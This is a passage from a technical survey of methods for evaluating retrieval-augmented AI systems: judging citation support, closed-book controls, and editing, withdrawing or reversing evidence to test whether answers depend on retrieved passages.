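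The clinical task was also easier in that the system had already picked out the quotes, so the judge did not have to search a long passage for the relevant sentence. The two people who checked the judge's labels had co-written the study and knew what the labels were supposed to mean. The 15 researchers in the other study received claims from many topics and had to decide whether the sources supported every aspect of each claim.

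The samples differ as well. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the judge had labeled ten claims (14%) as unsupported or contradicted. Such claims made up only 1.7% of all the claims that the judge labeled for the 14 models. Complete lack of support is probably easier to recognize than partial support, so including so many of these claims may have raised the kappa.

In the video audit, the samples contained similar numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims among 101, and Gemini had rejected all of them, along with five that the annotator considered supported. This is strong evidence for Gemini's rejections but weaker evidence about the claims it accepted, which were about 95% of the full set. The sample included only 50 accepted claims, and finding no errors among them is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 6%. At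 that rate, the true share of unsupported claims would be roughly double the share Gemini reported.

High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about rejections, the cases that matter most. Suppose that two judges each reject 20 of 300 citations, with six rejected by both. They agree on 272 citations, or 91%, but their agreement on rejections is only 0.30 (6 of 20). Goo and colleagues found this pattern among three judges on 300 real citations. Agreement was between 0.27 and 0.30 for rejections and between 0.90 and 0.96 for acceptances.

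A judge might also favor answers from its own model family. In the clinical study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 60.5% of its own claims as fully supported, while a second judge, GPT-5-mini, rated 55.6% of them that way. For claims by GPT-5.4, the two judges' rates differed by less than a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues saw no evidence of favoritism across their judges, but repeating the scoring with a judge from another company is an inexpensive check.

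Finally, the judges in the two high-agreement studies are newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and may be better. No study here tested old and new judges on the same claims with the same human labels, so the effects of the model, the task and the sample cannot be separated.

### Letting the model pass answers but not fail them

One safeguard is to allow the model only to pass answers, and to require it to quote the page that supports each answer it passes. People assign every adverse label, so no system loses credit because of the model's misreading, and people spend their time on the answers that the model could not pass.

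The scheme protects against strict judges. With a lenient judge, it could make the scores less accurate, because people correct the false fails but not the false passes. The TREC 2024 labels allow a rough estimate of this effect. If only full support counts as a pass, people working from scratch passed 40.8% of pairs and GPT-4o passed 46.1%. Had people reviewed only the pairs that GPT-4o failed, they would have passed another 10.4% of all pairs, for a total of 56.5%. About a third of GPT-4o's passes were pairs that people had not considered fully supported.

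GPT-4o did not have to quote anything at TREC, and the quotation requirement should prevent some of these errors. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, and a person can compare a quote with a claim much faster than read the page. But a genuine quote may support only part of a claim, as happened with most of Claude Opus 5's claims in the clinical study. A project that uses this scheme should therefore have people read a random sample of the claims that pass, too.

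### Anchoring a judge to human labels

Another safeguard is to test the judge on gold labels, which are human verdicts that the project treats as correct, and to set its threshold from the results. Goo and colleagues do this with a judge that returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a passage supports a claim. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have labeled unsupported, and sort the judge's scores for them from lowest to highest.
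2. Choose the share α of unsupported citations that the project is willing to miss, and calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Use the *k*th score as the threshold. Flag every new citation that scores at or below it, so that a person can review it.

With 99 labeled citations and α = 0.10, *k* is 90. A new unsupported citation's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th score. This guarantee holds even if the judge is mediocre, but a worse judge will flag more good citations.

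The guarantee depends on new unsupported citations being similar to those used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues set theirs with QASA, a set of questions about research papers, where the unsupported examples were other passages from the same paper. The threshold caught the intended 90% of unsupported citations on QASA questions not used for calibration, but only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact. The SciFact passages were closer to the subject of the claim, and the judge gave them an average score of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the QASA passages.

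Real citation errors are more likely to resemble the harder SciFact cases, because a search usually returns passages on the right subject. A project therefore needs labeled errors from its own system. Recalibrating on those errors restores the guarantee, but it raises the threshold and gives reviewers more to read. With the QASA threshold, the procedure flagged only 3% to 6% of the citations from two literature-search systems, but a realistic workload would be higher.

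Human labels can also correct the overall score instead of the threshold. In both cases, the labels concern only support. When Goo and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with the yes-or-no conclusions of 843 medical studies, agreement was almost exactly at chance (kappa = 0.02).

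## Correct answers that did not need the retrieved passages

An answer can be correct and fully supported by the evidence even if the model would have given the same answer without the passages. Neither manual evidence review nor a model judge can detect this, because both only compare the finished answer with the evidence. Asking the same questions again without the passages is an easy but partial check.

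### Routes around the evidence

A model can answer correctly without the retrieved passage by recalling the answer from training. On a multiple-choice test, it can also eliminate the wrong options. If a question about the date of a bridge offers 1931, 1066 and 2190, the model can choose 1931 without reading the retrieved town history. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) had to guard against this in *URAG* when they turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. With a plain prompt for writing wrong options, only 31% of the questions from one source passed their difficulty check. A better prompt and repeated rewriting raised the share to 96%.

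Guessing is a third route. A model that picks at random answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly.

Agents that search the web can also answer from the search snippets alone and cite a page they never opened. A search typically returns a title, an address and a short snippet for each page, and the agent chooses which pages to open.

### The closed-book control

A closed-book answer is the answer the model gives to the same question with no passages supplied. Zhou and colleagues use these answers to split a test set in two for each model: the questions it answers correctly closed-book, and the rest. The developer then runs every question with passages and counts the gains (wrong before, correct now) and the losses (correct before, wrong now). For *N* questions,

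accuracy with passages − closed-book accuracy = (gains − losses) / *N*.

In this invented example with 100 questions, the total barely moves.

| | Correct with passages | Wrong with passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct closed-book | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong closed-book | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

With the retrieved passages, accuracy rises only from 60% to 62%, but 32 answers change between right and wrong. The passages correct 17 of the 40 wrong answers (42.5%) and make 15 of the 60 correct ones wrong (25%). If the developers could prevent the losses and keep the gains, accuracy would be 77%. Subtracting 25% from 42.5% would be meaningless because the two rates have different denominators, as Zhou and colleagues warn about their own rates.

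Published totals often don't show how many answers retrieval improved and how many it made worse. On a set of coding questions, Nguyen and colleagues report scores of 88% for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval and 86% with a basic RAG system. This drop could mean that retrieval made 2% of the answers worse and improved none, or that it made 14% worse and improved 12%.

A large difference between the totals allows a firmer conclusion. In *CUE-R* (2026), Qwen-3 8B answered 58% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly with retrieval (116 questions) and 22% without it (44 questions). The model therefore answered at least 72 of those 116 questions incorrectly without retrieval.

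*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) compares never searching and always searching with an oracle that picks the better of the two answers to each question. The oracle's lead over never searching is the average gain from retrieval, and its lead over always searching is the average loss. For a Llama model on NQ-Open, one quality score averaged 0.306 without passages, 0.345 with them and 0.448 for the oracle, so the net improvement of 0.039 was a gain of 0.142 minus a loss of 0.103. A second quality score averaged 0.439 without passages and 0.329 with them, so whether retrieval appears to help can depend on the scoring rule.

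Two systems with the same total can also differ greatly in how much they depend on their passages. Zhou and colleagues gave two small models 500 trivia questions, first without passages and then with passages that included one supporting the reference answer. The table's last three rows are estimates from their published rates and counts, averaged over two instructions and three positions of the supporting passage.

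| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct closed-book | 338 | 259 |
| Losses with passages | about 48 | about 30 |
| Gains with passages | about 116 | about 176 |
| Correct with passages | about 406 (81%) | about 405 (81%) |

The final scores are nearly equal, but the passages improved Qwen's score by 29 points and Llama's by 14. Some of the losses may be harmless changes of wording that exact-match scoring marked as wrong.

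### Running the control properly

The closed-book prompt should ask for a best guess, because a cautious model may otherwise decline to answer, and its low score will look like ignorance. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question in one set about recent facts when it had no passages, so we can't tell from this how many it could have answered.

The split also has to be made using the model under test. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that, without retrieval, a DeepSeek model scored 36.7% on exact match and Qwen3-32B scored 18.6% on the same 3,869 questions. The researchers therefore chose Qwen to write the answers in their search experiments, and concluded that its correct answers depend on the evidence. The choice was sensible, but the conclusion is too strong, because Qwen answers nearly a fifth of the questions correctly with no evidence.

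Chance can move items between the two groups. If a model's answers vary from run to run, some of its correct closed-book answers were lucky, and it would answer those questions incorrectly in a second closed-book run. Running the closed-book test twice shows how many answers change by chance.

Some projects remove the questions that models can answer closed-book. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, put 1,604 questions to three models and removed the 190 that more than one of them answered correctly. The paper acknowledges that these models' closed-book scores on the remaining questions are too low to serve as an independent baseline, because the filter kept only questions that at most one of them had answered correctly.

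Even a careful control does not show for certain whether the model used its evidence. A model that answers 1931 closed-book may still read the year from the town history when it has the passage. If the closed-book answer was wrong and the new one is correct, the passages probably made the difference, but the model may have just taken the only year in the flood record. Tang and colleagues therefore credit retrieval with a correct answer only if the model could not answer correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. They also recommend a third run with gold evidence, which helps separate a failure to find the right passages from a failure to use them. Fully testing whether the evidence changed the answer requires editing the evidence, which the next section covers.

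### Correct answers from insufficient passages

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked how often models answer correctly when their passages don't contain enough information. They call a context (the passages in the input) sufficient if it allows some plausible answer to the question. Sufficiency differs from support because it depends on the question and passages, not on the model's answer. The answer that the context allows can also be false, so the guidebook with the misprinted year would count as sufficient.

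Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled whether the passages were sufficient after seeing one worked example. It matched human labels in 93.0% of 115 cases, compared with 80.9% for checking whether the passages contain the reference answer. The published precision and recall imply that about four of the 53 cases it labeled insufficient were sufficient, so some correct answers counted as lacking enough evidence did have it.

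The main tests used FreshQA, HotpotQA, and Musique. FreshQA's questions are about facts that change over time, and each Musique question chains together two to four simpler ones. Another language model helped decide whether the answers were correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the context was insufficient. The last column covers the cases that people labeled, 52 of which had insufficient context.

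| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA | Human-labeled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 | 61.4 | 59.5 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3 | 40.4 | 38.3 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9 | 10.1 | 37.9 | 9.6 |

The three larger models answered between a third and three-fifths of the benchmark questions correctly without sufficient evidence. Their rates were much lower on the human-labeled cases, which Joren and colleagues had selected to be difficult and dependent on context. The difference therefore probably comes mostly from the questions, and the benchmark rates may not hold for a company's own documents.

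The paper offers eight explanations. In three of them, the model could have been correct without the passages, by answering from training, guessing on a yes-or-no question, or choosing from a short list of possibilities. In another, the labeling model or the scoring model made a mistake.

In the remaining four cases, the passages helped but were not enough. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages describe the game and state that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. In another case, the passages name the actresses in a film, but the model has to know from training what role one of them played in a television series. Other questions need a long chain of cross-references, or are ambiguous and the model happens to choose the intended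 meaning.

Joren and colleagues think recall from training explains most of these answers. However, they still found many correct answers from insufficient context after removing questions the model could answer without passages. They don't report how many answers each explanation covers, so the share that did not depend on the passages is unknown. A label of "insufficient" is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the passages.

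### Newer closed-book figures

The models in that study are now two years old. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested newer models without tools on four difficult benchmarks, including BrowseComp. Across 24 model-benchmark pairs, the models answered between 20.4% and 62.0% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts, with an average of 38.9%. These percentages would be lower if the models had only one attempt at each question.

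The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. Without retrieval, every model they tested scored below 2% on these questions. People with web search solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp, so the new questions were not much harder to research.

Closed-book scores can help distinguish models that perform about equally well with search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 averaged 61.4% and 60.4% on BrowseComp with search. In closed-book tests, MiniMax answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, while DeepSeek did so on only 20.4%. On the new questions, where recall was almost useless, DeepSeek scored 38.3% with search and MiniMax 28.0%. The model with the lower closed-book score did better on the new questions, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

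Benchmarks differ widely in how much they test retrieval. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports that, without any passages, GPT-5 mini could recover most of its score on KILT, a set of tests based on Wikipedia, but could recall almost nothing usable on BrowseComp-Plus. For larger models given four attempts, *LiveBrowseComp* reports closed-book scores of roughly 20% to 44% on BrowseComp-Plus.

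Retrieval also helps unevenly within a benchmark. *CWM* (2026) split questions into halves by perplexity, which is low for text that a model rates as probable. For three models, retrieval added only 0.4 to 0.7 points on the low-perplexity half and 4.9 to 7.6 points on the other. The small gains are averages, so they could again result from gains and losses that cancel out.

### Search results that the model did not open

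Recent facts also help show how closely models read what they find. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers had reported for the tested models. The facts concern drug labels, company finances, athletes' clubs, deaths, senior company officers and the classification of chemicals. Each has an outdated value and a current one, so outdated answers can be identified. Some current values can still be guessed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching, and some of the changes, such as those in quarterly revenue, are partly predictable.

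In the main experiment, seven model configurations received the same ten search results for each fact, always including the page that gave the current value. The tool trace, a log of the model's searches and page requests, showed which pages each model had opened. Walters and colleagues sorted the episodes (single runs on one prompt) into three groups by reading depth. A citation counted as contradicted if the cited page contradicted the value in the answer, and people had to confirm every such finding.

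| | Snippets only | Opened a page but did not cite it | Opened a page and cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 87 of 1,366 (6.4%) | 17 of 990 (1.7%) | 8 of 632 (1.3%) |
| Answers with a contradicted citation | 62 of 962 (6.4%) | 11 of 683 (1.6%) | 29 of 1,258 (2.3%) |

Outdated answers were about five times as common when the model read only snippets as when it opened and cited a page, but most snippet-only answers were not outdated. In a separate run with OpenAI's own web search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of episodes, and its accuracy on plain open questions was 93.5%. At least one snippet contained the current value for 90% of the finance facts and 91% of the deaths, but for only 8% of the drug labels. A correct snippet-only answer about a drug label therefore more likely came from a guess or an inference.

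The models chose whether to open a page, so these comparisons show only associations. Qwen3-8b and two configurations of gemma-4-31b opened no page in 56% to 76% of their episodes, compared with 3% to 13% for the other four. Those three also had the highest overall rates of contradicted citations, so differences between models may explain part of the gap between snippets and pages.

The rate of outdated answers also varies by subject. Among the six open-weight configurations, 53 of 262 snippet-only answers about sports were outdated (20.2%), compared with 1 of 48 when the model opened and cited a page. Without these sports episodes, the pooled rates are about 3.1% for snippets and 1.2% for opened and cited pages, so the difference shrinks from about five percentage points to two.

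A smaller experiment by Walters and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect. They took 50 athletes who had changed clubs and asked three models whether a claim naming the old club was accurate. They varied what the models received and counted how often each accepted the outdated claim. The totals differ because some replies were empty.

| Evidence supplied | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
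|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the page in the prompt nearly eliminated the error for two models and halved it for the third. Gemma did not open a page in any of its 14 failures, which fits the view that failing to read the page caused many of them.

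The results for qwen3-8b also show that an outdated answer need not come from training. The model accepted the old club once without evidence and 16 times with search results, although the search was supposed to prevent this error. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet still gave the old club, so the model may have relied on outdated evidence. It may also have been more likely to accept any claim once it had search results.

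Opening a page doesn't prove that the model used it, either. Qwen3-8b still accepted the outdated claim eight times with the current page in its prompt. In another test, models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed attempts, repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened. With the same search results and pages available, 41 succeeded. They did no rerun without the repeated prompt, so some of the 41 might have succeeded on any second try. Still, the result suggests that models had sometimes opened a page with the right answer and failed to apply it.

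## Changing the evidence to test whether the answer depends on it

Suppose two systems receive the question about the Tarn Street Bridge together with the town history. Both answer "The bridge opened in 1931" and cite the town history. A tester changes the year in the passage to 1934 and runs both systems again. One now answers 1934 and the other still answers 1931, which shows that only the first used the passage. The original answers could not show this because they were identical.

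In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Kate Zhang and Yuante Li generalize this into a proposition. For the record of any run, meaning the steps a system took and its final answer, two systems can exist that produce exactly this record on the original evidence *E* but respond differently when the evidence changes. The proof constructs two systems that behave identically on *E* and differ only on some altered version of it, where one follows the change and the other keeps its old answer. A scorer that has only the record from *E* and the reference answer receives the same input for both systems, so it must give them the same verdict, whether it is a matching rule, a model judge or a careful human reviewer.

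The proof shows that such pairs of systems are possible, not that they are common. A single run therefore can't establish with certainty that the model used the passage, but it can still be good evidence. For example, if a passage contains a twelve-digit order number created this morning and the model repeats it, neither memory nor luck is a plausible explanation. The proof matters most for well-known facts and multiple-choice questions, where the model has other ways to reach the answer.

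The proposition also covers only scorers that work from the visible record. Someone who could inspect the model's internal computation would have more information. Changing the evidence establishes how answers respond to particular changes, but it does not completely remove the problem, because two systems could agree on every edit a tester tries and differ on the next one.

### Leaving the evidence intact, withdrawing it and reversing it

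Zhang and Li run the same system on three altered versions of its evidence. The table applies their design to the bridge question.

| Version | Change to the passages | Response that follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Shuffle the passages | 1931 |
| Withdrawn | Delete every passage that states or implies the opening year | a different answer, or a warning that the passages do not give the year |
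| Reversed | Change the opening year to 1934 wherever it occurs | 1934 |

An edit that leaves the evidence intact shows how often answers change for other reasons. Language models' answers often vary from run to run, so a changed answer means little without this comparison. In Zhang and Li's main experiment, answers stayed the same 98% of the time both after such an edit and when the researchers reran the system.

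Other researchers use variations on this design. Deswal creates one version with irrelevant passages added, one with the supporting evidence removed, and one with an added source that contradicts the original. The last version differs from a reversal, where all the passages agree on the new answer. A stronger commercial model missed fewer conflicts than the open models in the study, but it still missed some.

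*CUE-R* removes a passage, duplicates it, or replaces it with one that does not support the answer. Replacement keeps the number of passages the same, which helps rule out that an answer changed only because the input became shorter. *CUE-R* also records changes in grounding and confidence, since removing a passage can weaken an answer's support without making the answer wrong. *ProvenAI* (2026) checks whether removing a source changes the answer or its citations, and scores this separately from correctness.

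Testing agents that search several times takes more care, because a missing document can change every later search. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results and replays the run from that point, copying all earlier steps from the log. It repeats this for each document in each search. It attributes any later difference to the deleted document alone, which is safe only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its original steps. If the agent's output varies by chance, the test also needs replays with the full list.

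### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine correctness with the two tests that change what the evidence supports. For each question, let *c* be the reference answer and *c*′ the answer that the reversed evidence supports. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be the system's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed evidence. Then

Evidence-grounded accuracy = Pr[*a*₁ = *c*, and (*a*₂ ≠ *a*₁ or the system flags that evidence is missing), and *a*₃ = *c*′].

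They measured it on AI agents that write and run code to analyze biological data files. These agents did not retrieve passages and had no web access, so the results do not estimate how often a RAG system ignores its evidence. The test had 18 multiple-choice questions about measurements of individual cells, and three Claude models attempted each question three times. The models answered correctly 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

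One question asks which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. For the withdrawn version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data. For the reversed version, they swapped its values with those of another option, PAX7. Six agents, some built on OpenAI models, made 16 attempts, and all 16 were correct on the original data.

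- In three attempts, the agent flagged the missing gene and switched to PAX7 after the swap.
- In two, it switched to PAX7 after the swap but had still chosen PECAM1, without a flag, when the gene was missing. It could have done this by ruling out the other options.
- In the remaining 11, it answered PECAM1 on every version.

Accuracy on this question was therefore 16 out of 16, and evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 out of 16. On the original data, Claude Opus 5.5's steps and answer looked like a careful analyst's. After the deletion, the model wrote that PECAM1 was not in the data but still chose it as "the only option left".

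The multiple-choice format made removing the evidence a harsh test, because the agents had to pick an answer. Across all 18 questions, the Claude models still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit without the evidence. When Zhang and Li added an option to say that the data were insufficient, this fell to 31%, and no agent chose that option when the data were intact. A test of a RAG system should also let the model respond that the passages do not contain the answer.

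Ranking the agents by evidence-grounded accuracy instead of accuracy nearly reversed their order. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly but had evidence-grounded accuracies of 31% and 33%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, 87%, and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't mention that anything was missing. If only explicit statements that something is missing count, all six agents score between 17% and 28%. With so few agents, the near-reversal could also be due to chance.

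To find out why the agents kept their old answers, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The table gives the results for the Claude models, in percent.

| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the data | 94 | 91 |
| Correct without the data | 87 | 27 |
| Followed the reversed evidence | 58 | 93 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

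The agents could evidently analyze the data, since hiding the names barely changed their accuracy on the original files. Their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have competed with the data. The codes also remove other verbal cues, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation. For a RAG system, a tester could replace the names in both the question and the passages with invented ones. A system that answers from memory about famous bridges may well follow the evidence when it works with a client's private files.

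Runs with altered evidence also need a new reference answer. If a tester changes 1931 to 1934 in the passages but still matches answers against 1931, a system that follows the evidence will fail and one that ignores it will pass. Zhang and Li found this problem in the biology benchmark when they compared pairs of attempts, one that followed the reversed data and one that did not. The benchmark gave the higher score to the attempt that ignored the change in nearly nine out of ten pairs. A Claude judge given the old reference answer did much the same.

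### False values in retrieved passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a reversal test on RAG answers. They found a value, typically a date, that occurred in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false value everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the new value, they counted the answer as coming from the passages, and if it gave the old value, from memory. They skipped values that occurred in the question, because editing those would have changed what it asked.

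When six open-weight models were tested on one set of Wikipedia questions, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. For the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation, even though the edit had removed the answer's value from every passage.

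A classifier trained to check support did no better than chance at identifying answers that the model gave from memory. Abbas and colleagues think any support check would fail here, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument about ordinary answers, but in their test the cited passage gave a different value from the answer, so a competent support check should have rejected it. The result may be due more to a weak classifier than to a limit on support checks in general.

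**Unnatural edits.** A model may reject altered evidence because the alteration looks wrong, even if it would have relied on the original passage. Abbas and colleagues tested this by varying how far they moved the date. The table gives the percentage of answers that came from memory.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
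| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

For the smaller model, the rate more than triples from the smallest change to the largest. No single row gives the true rate, so a project should report how large its edits were. Small inconsistencies in the edits can also change the rate. Abbas and colleagues at first edited each passage's text but not its title, so the two could contradict each other. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

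In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave the altered value but also gave a different one from memory and disputed the source. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the passage. The majority verdict of human annotators differed from the automatic label on 20 of 116 answers. Of those 20, 15 were answers that disputed the source in this way, which the annotators attributed to memory.

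Implausible edits probably explain less of the result in Zhang and Li's study, where agents followed 61% of all reversals and 67% of those that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types. But even a plausible edit can leave traces in the file. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name in a compressed file's header, so the researchers rewrote every file, including the originals, in the same way.

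*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) describes a procedure for making cleaner edits. It starts with the sentences that support the answer and any others that depend on them. In the bridge example, changing "1931" to "1934" also requires changing the passage that puts the opening three years after 1928. The replacement must be plausible, of the same type as the original, and different from every accepted form of the old answer. A program updates the dependent sentences to match, then checks that nothing still supports the old answer and that the edit has not introduced a contradiction. People review the pairs of original and edited evidence without seeing any model's output, and they discard doubtful pairs instead of repairing them once testing has begun.

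### The misleading rate in RAG-Stress

Zhou and colleagues use a reversal test to measure how often false evidence replaces a correct answer. Let *K* be the set of questions that a model answers correctly closed-book. For these questions, they edit one statement so that it supports a planted wrong answer, and calculate

Misleading rate = (number of questions in *K* where the new answer matches the planted answer and not the reference answer) / |*K*|.

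If a model answers 200 questions correctly closed-book and switches to the planted answer on 60 of them, its misleading rate is 30%. Restricting the count to *K* excludes questions the model would have answered wrongly anyway.

Each model answered questions under two different instructions. The Strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. The Soft instruction told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table gives the misleading rates on TriviaQA questions, in percent, averaged over the models in each group and over three positions of the planted answer in the passage.

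| Models | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial or other large models used through an API | 21.9 | 9.8 |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0 | 24.5 |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0 | 37.6 |

The Strict prompt produced a higher misleading rate than the Soft prompt for every model on all three sets of general questions, with an average gap of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. How much a system uses its evidence therefore depends partly on its prompt, so a test should use the same prompt as the finished system. In a smaller experiment with two models under Strict, moving the planted answer from the middle of the passage to near the end also raised the misleading rate by about ten points.

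These rates are not comparable with those in *Cited but Unused*, where most answers followed the altered passages. Abbas and colleagues replaced the value throughout the passages and left out answers they could not classify. Zhou and colleagues edited one statement, kept every question in *K* in the denominator, and tested only questions the model could already answer.

Two checks support the claim that the edits caused the switches. In a separate run with 500 questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, the planted answer appeared in at most 0.3% of responses to the unedited passages, compared with 50% to 65% of responses to the edited ones. People also reviewed 1,000 edits and found that 88.1% read fluently, supported the planted answer, preserved the relation in the question and did not reveal the reference answer. Counting only these edits widened the gap between Strict and Soft from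 12.3 to 12.8 points. The matching rule's errors, covered earlier, are too small to explain that gap.

A high misleading rate is strong evidence that a model uses its passages, but every switch counted in the rate is also a wrong answer. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected the false statement or may make little use of any passage, true or false.

In the 500-question run, Strict raised the misleading rate by 14.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 9.7 points for Qwen3-8B. There was no sign that it also helped models accept true passages when their own answers were wrong, which could have justified the increase. The share of wrong closed-book answers that true passages corrected changed by −2.1 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to 1.0) for Llama and 0.1 points (−1.5 to 1.8) for Qwen. Whether a model should defer to its passages depends on whether they are more reliable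 than its memory. Passages from a company's own contracts probably are, but passages from the open web may not be.

### Answers with more than one sufficient source

Suppose the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1931 and also receives the town history, which gives the same date. Deleting the passage leaves the answer unchanged, because the model can produce it from memory. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. A removal test would suggest that the model did not use the passage, yet the same model might answer 1934 if the passage gave that date, which would count as use. Changing the date shows which source determines the answer when the two disagree, but not how much each contributed when they agreed.

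Two passages can overdetermine an answer in the same way. Yuan and colleagues tested this on long documents that state a fact in several places. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they hid either the location on the gold list or every location they had found. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct. Its last column covers facts whose key words or numbers occurred in only one place.

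| Model | Questions with copies | Gold location hidden | All known locations hidden | Single location hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

Hiding only the gold location would make most of these answers look independent of the document. Between 41% and 56% of them survived that test but failed when the copies were hidden too. The samples are small, but the effect is large for all four models. With every known location hidden, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered about half of the questions, possibly from memory, by inference from other parts of the document, or from copies that the annotators missed. Hiding every copy also does not show which one the model had read.

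A more sensitive removal test measures whether the answer becomes less probable, instead of waiting for it to change. For an answer *Y* to a question *X* with passages *C*, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the usual score for passage *cᵢ*:

*sᵢ* = log *p*(*Y* | *C*, *X*) − log *p*(*Y* | *C* without *cᵢ*, *X*).

A large positive score means that removing the passage makes the answer much less probable. Duplicate passages still get small scores, because removing either one changes little. To tell whether an answer came from the passages or the model's memory, the paper discards negative scores, divides each positive score by the sum of the positive scores, and credits any of the *k* passages whose share is at least 1/*k*. But if any score is positive, the passage with the largest score has a share of at least 1/*k*, so the rule credits it even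 if removing it makes almost no difference.

Abbas and colleagues tested how well removal scores separate answers that followed the passages from answers the model gave from memory. They measured the probability that a score ranks a random pair of answers, one of each kind, in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing one passage at a time gave 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without all the passages gave an average of 0.79. They conclude that even this better score mostly detects what the model knew rather than what it used.

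### Citations that move to a planted phrase

A model can also answer from memory and then attach a citation to whichever passage seems to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

They tested for it with Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. After the model answered a question, the researchers took a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, and appended it to a different document. They then ran the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for that statement. It did for 12% of random documents, 57% of documents it had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% of documents it had cited for something else.

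Wallat and colleagues summarize the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It also counts only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the test assumes adding the phrase does not change how the model reaches its answer.

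In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers copied the four words "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

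They also added a control without the planted phrase, and calculated

Effect of planting = Pr(model cites the passage with the phrase) − Pr(model cites the same passage without it).

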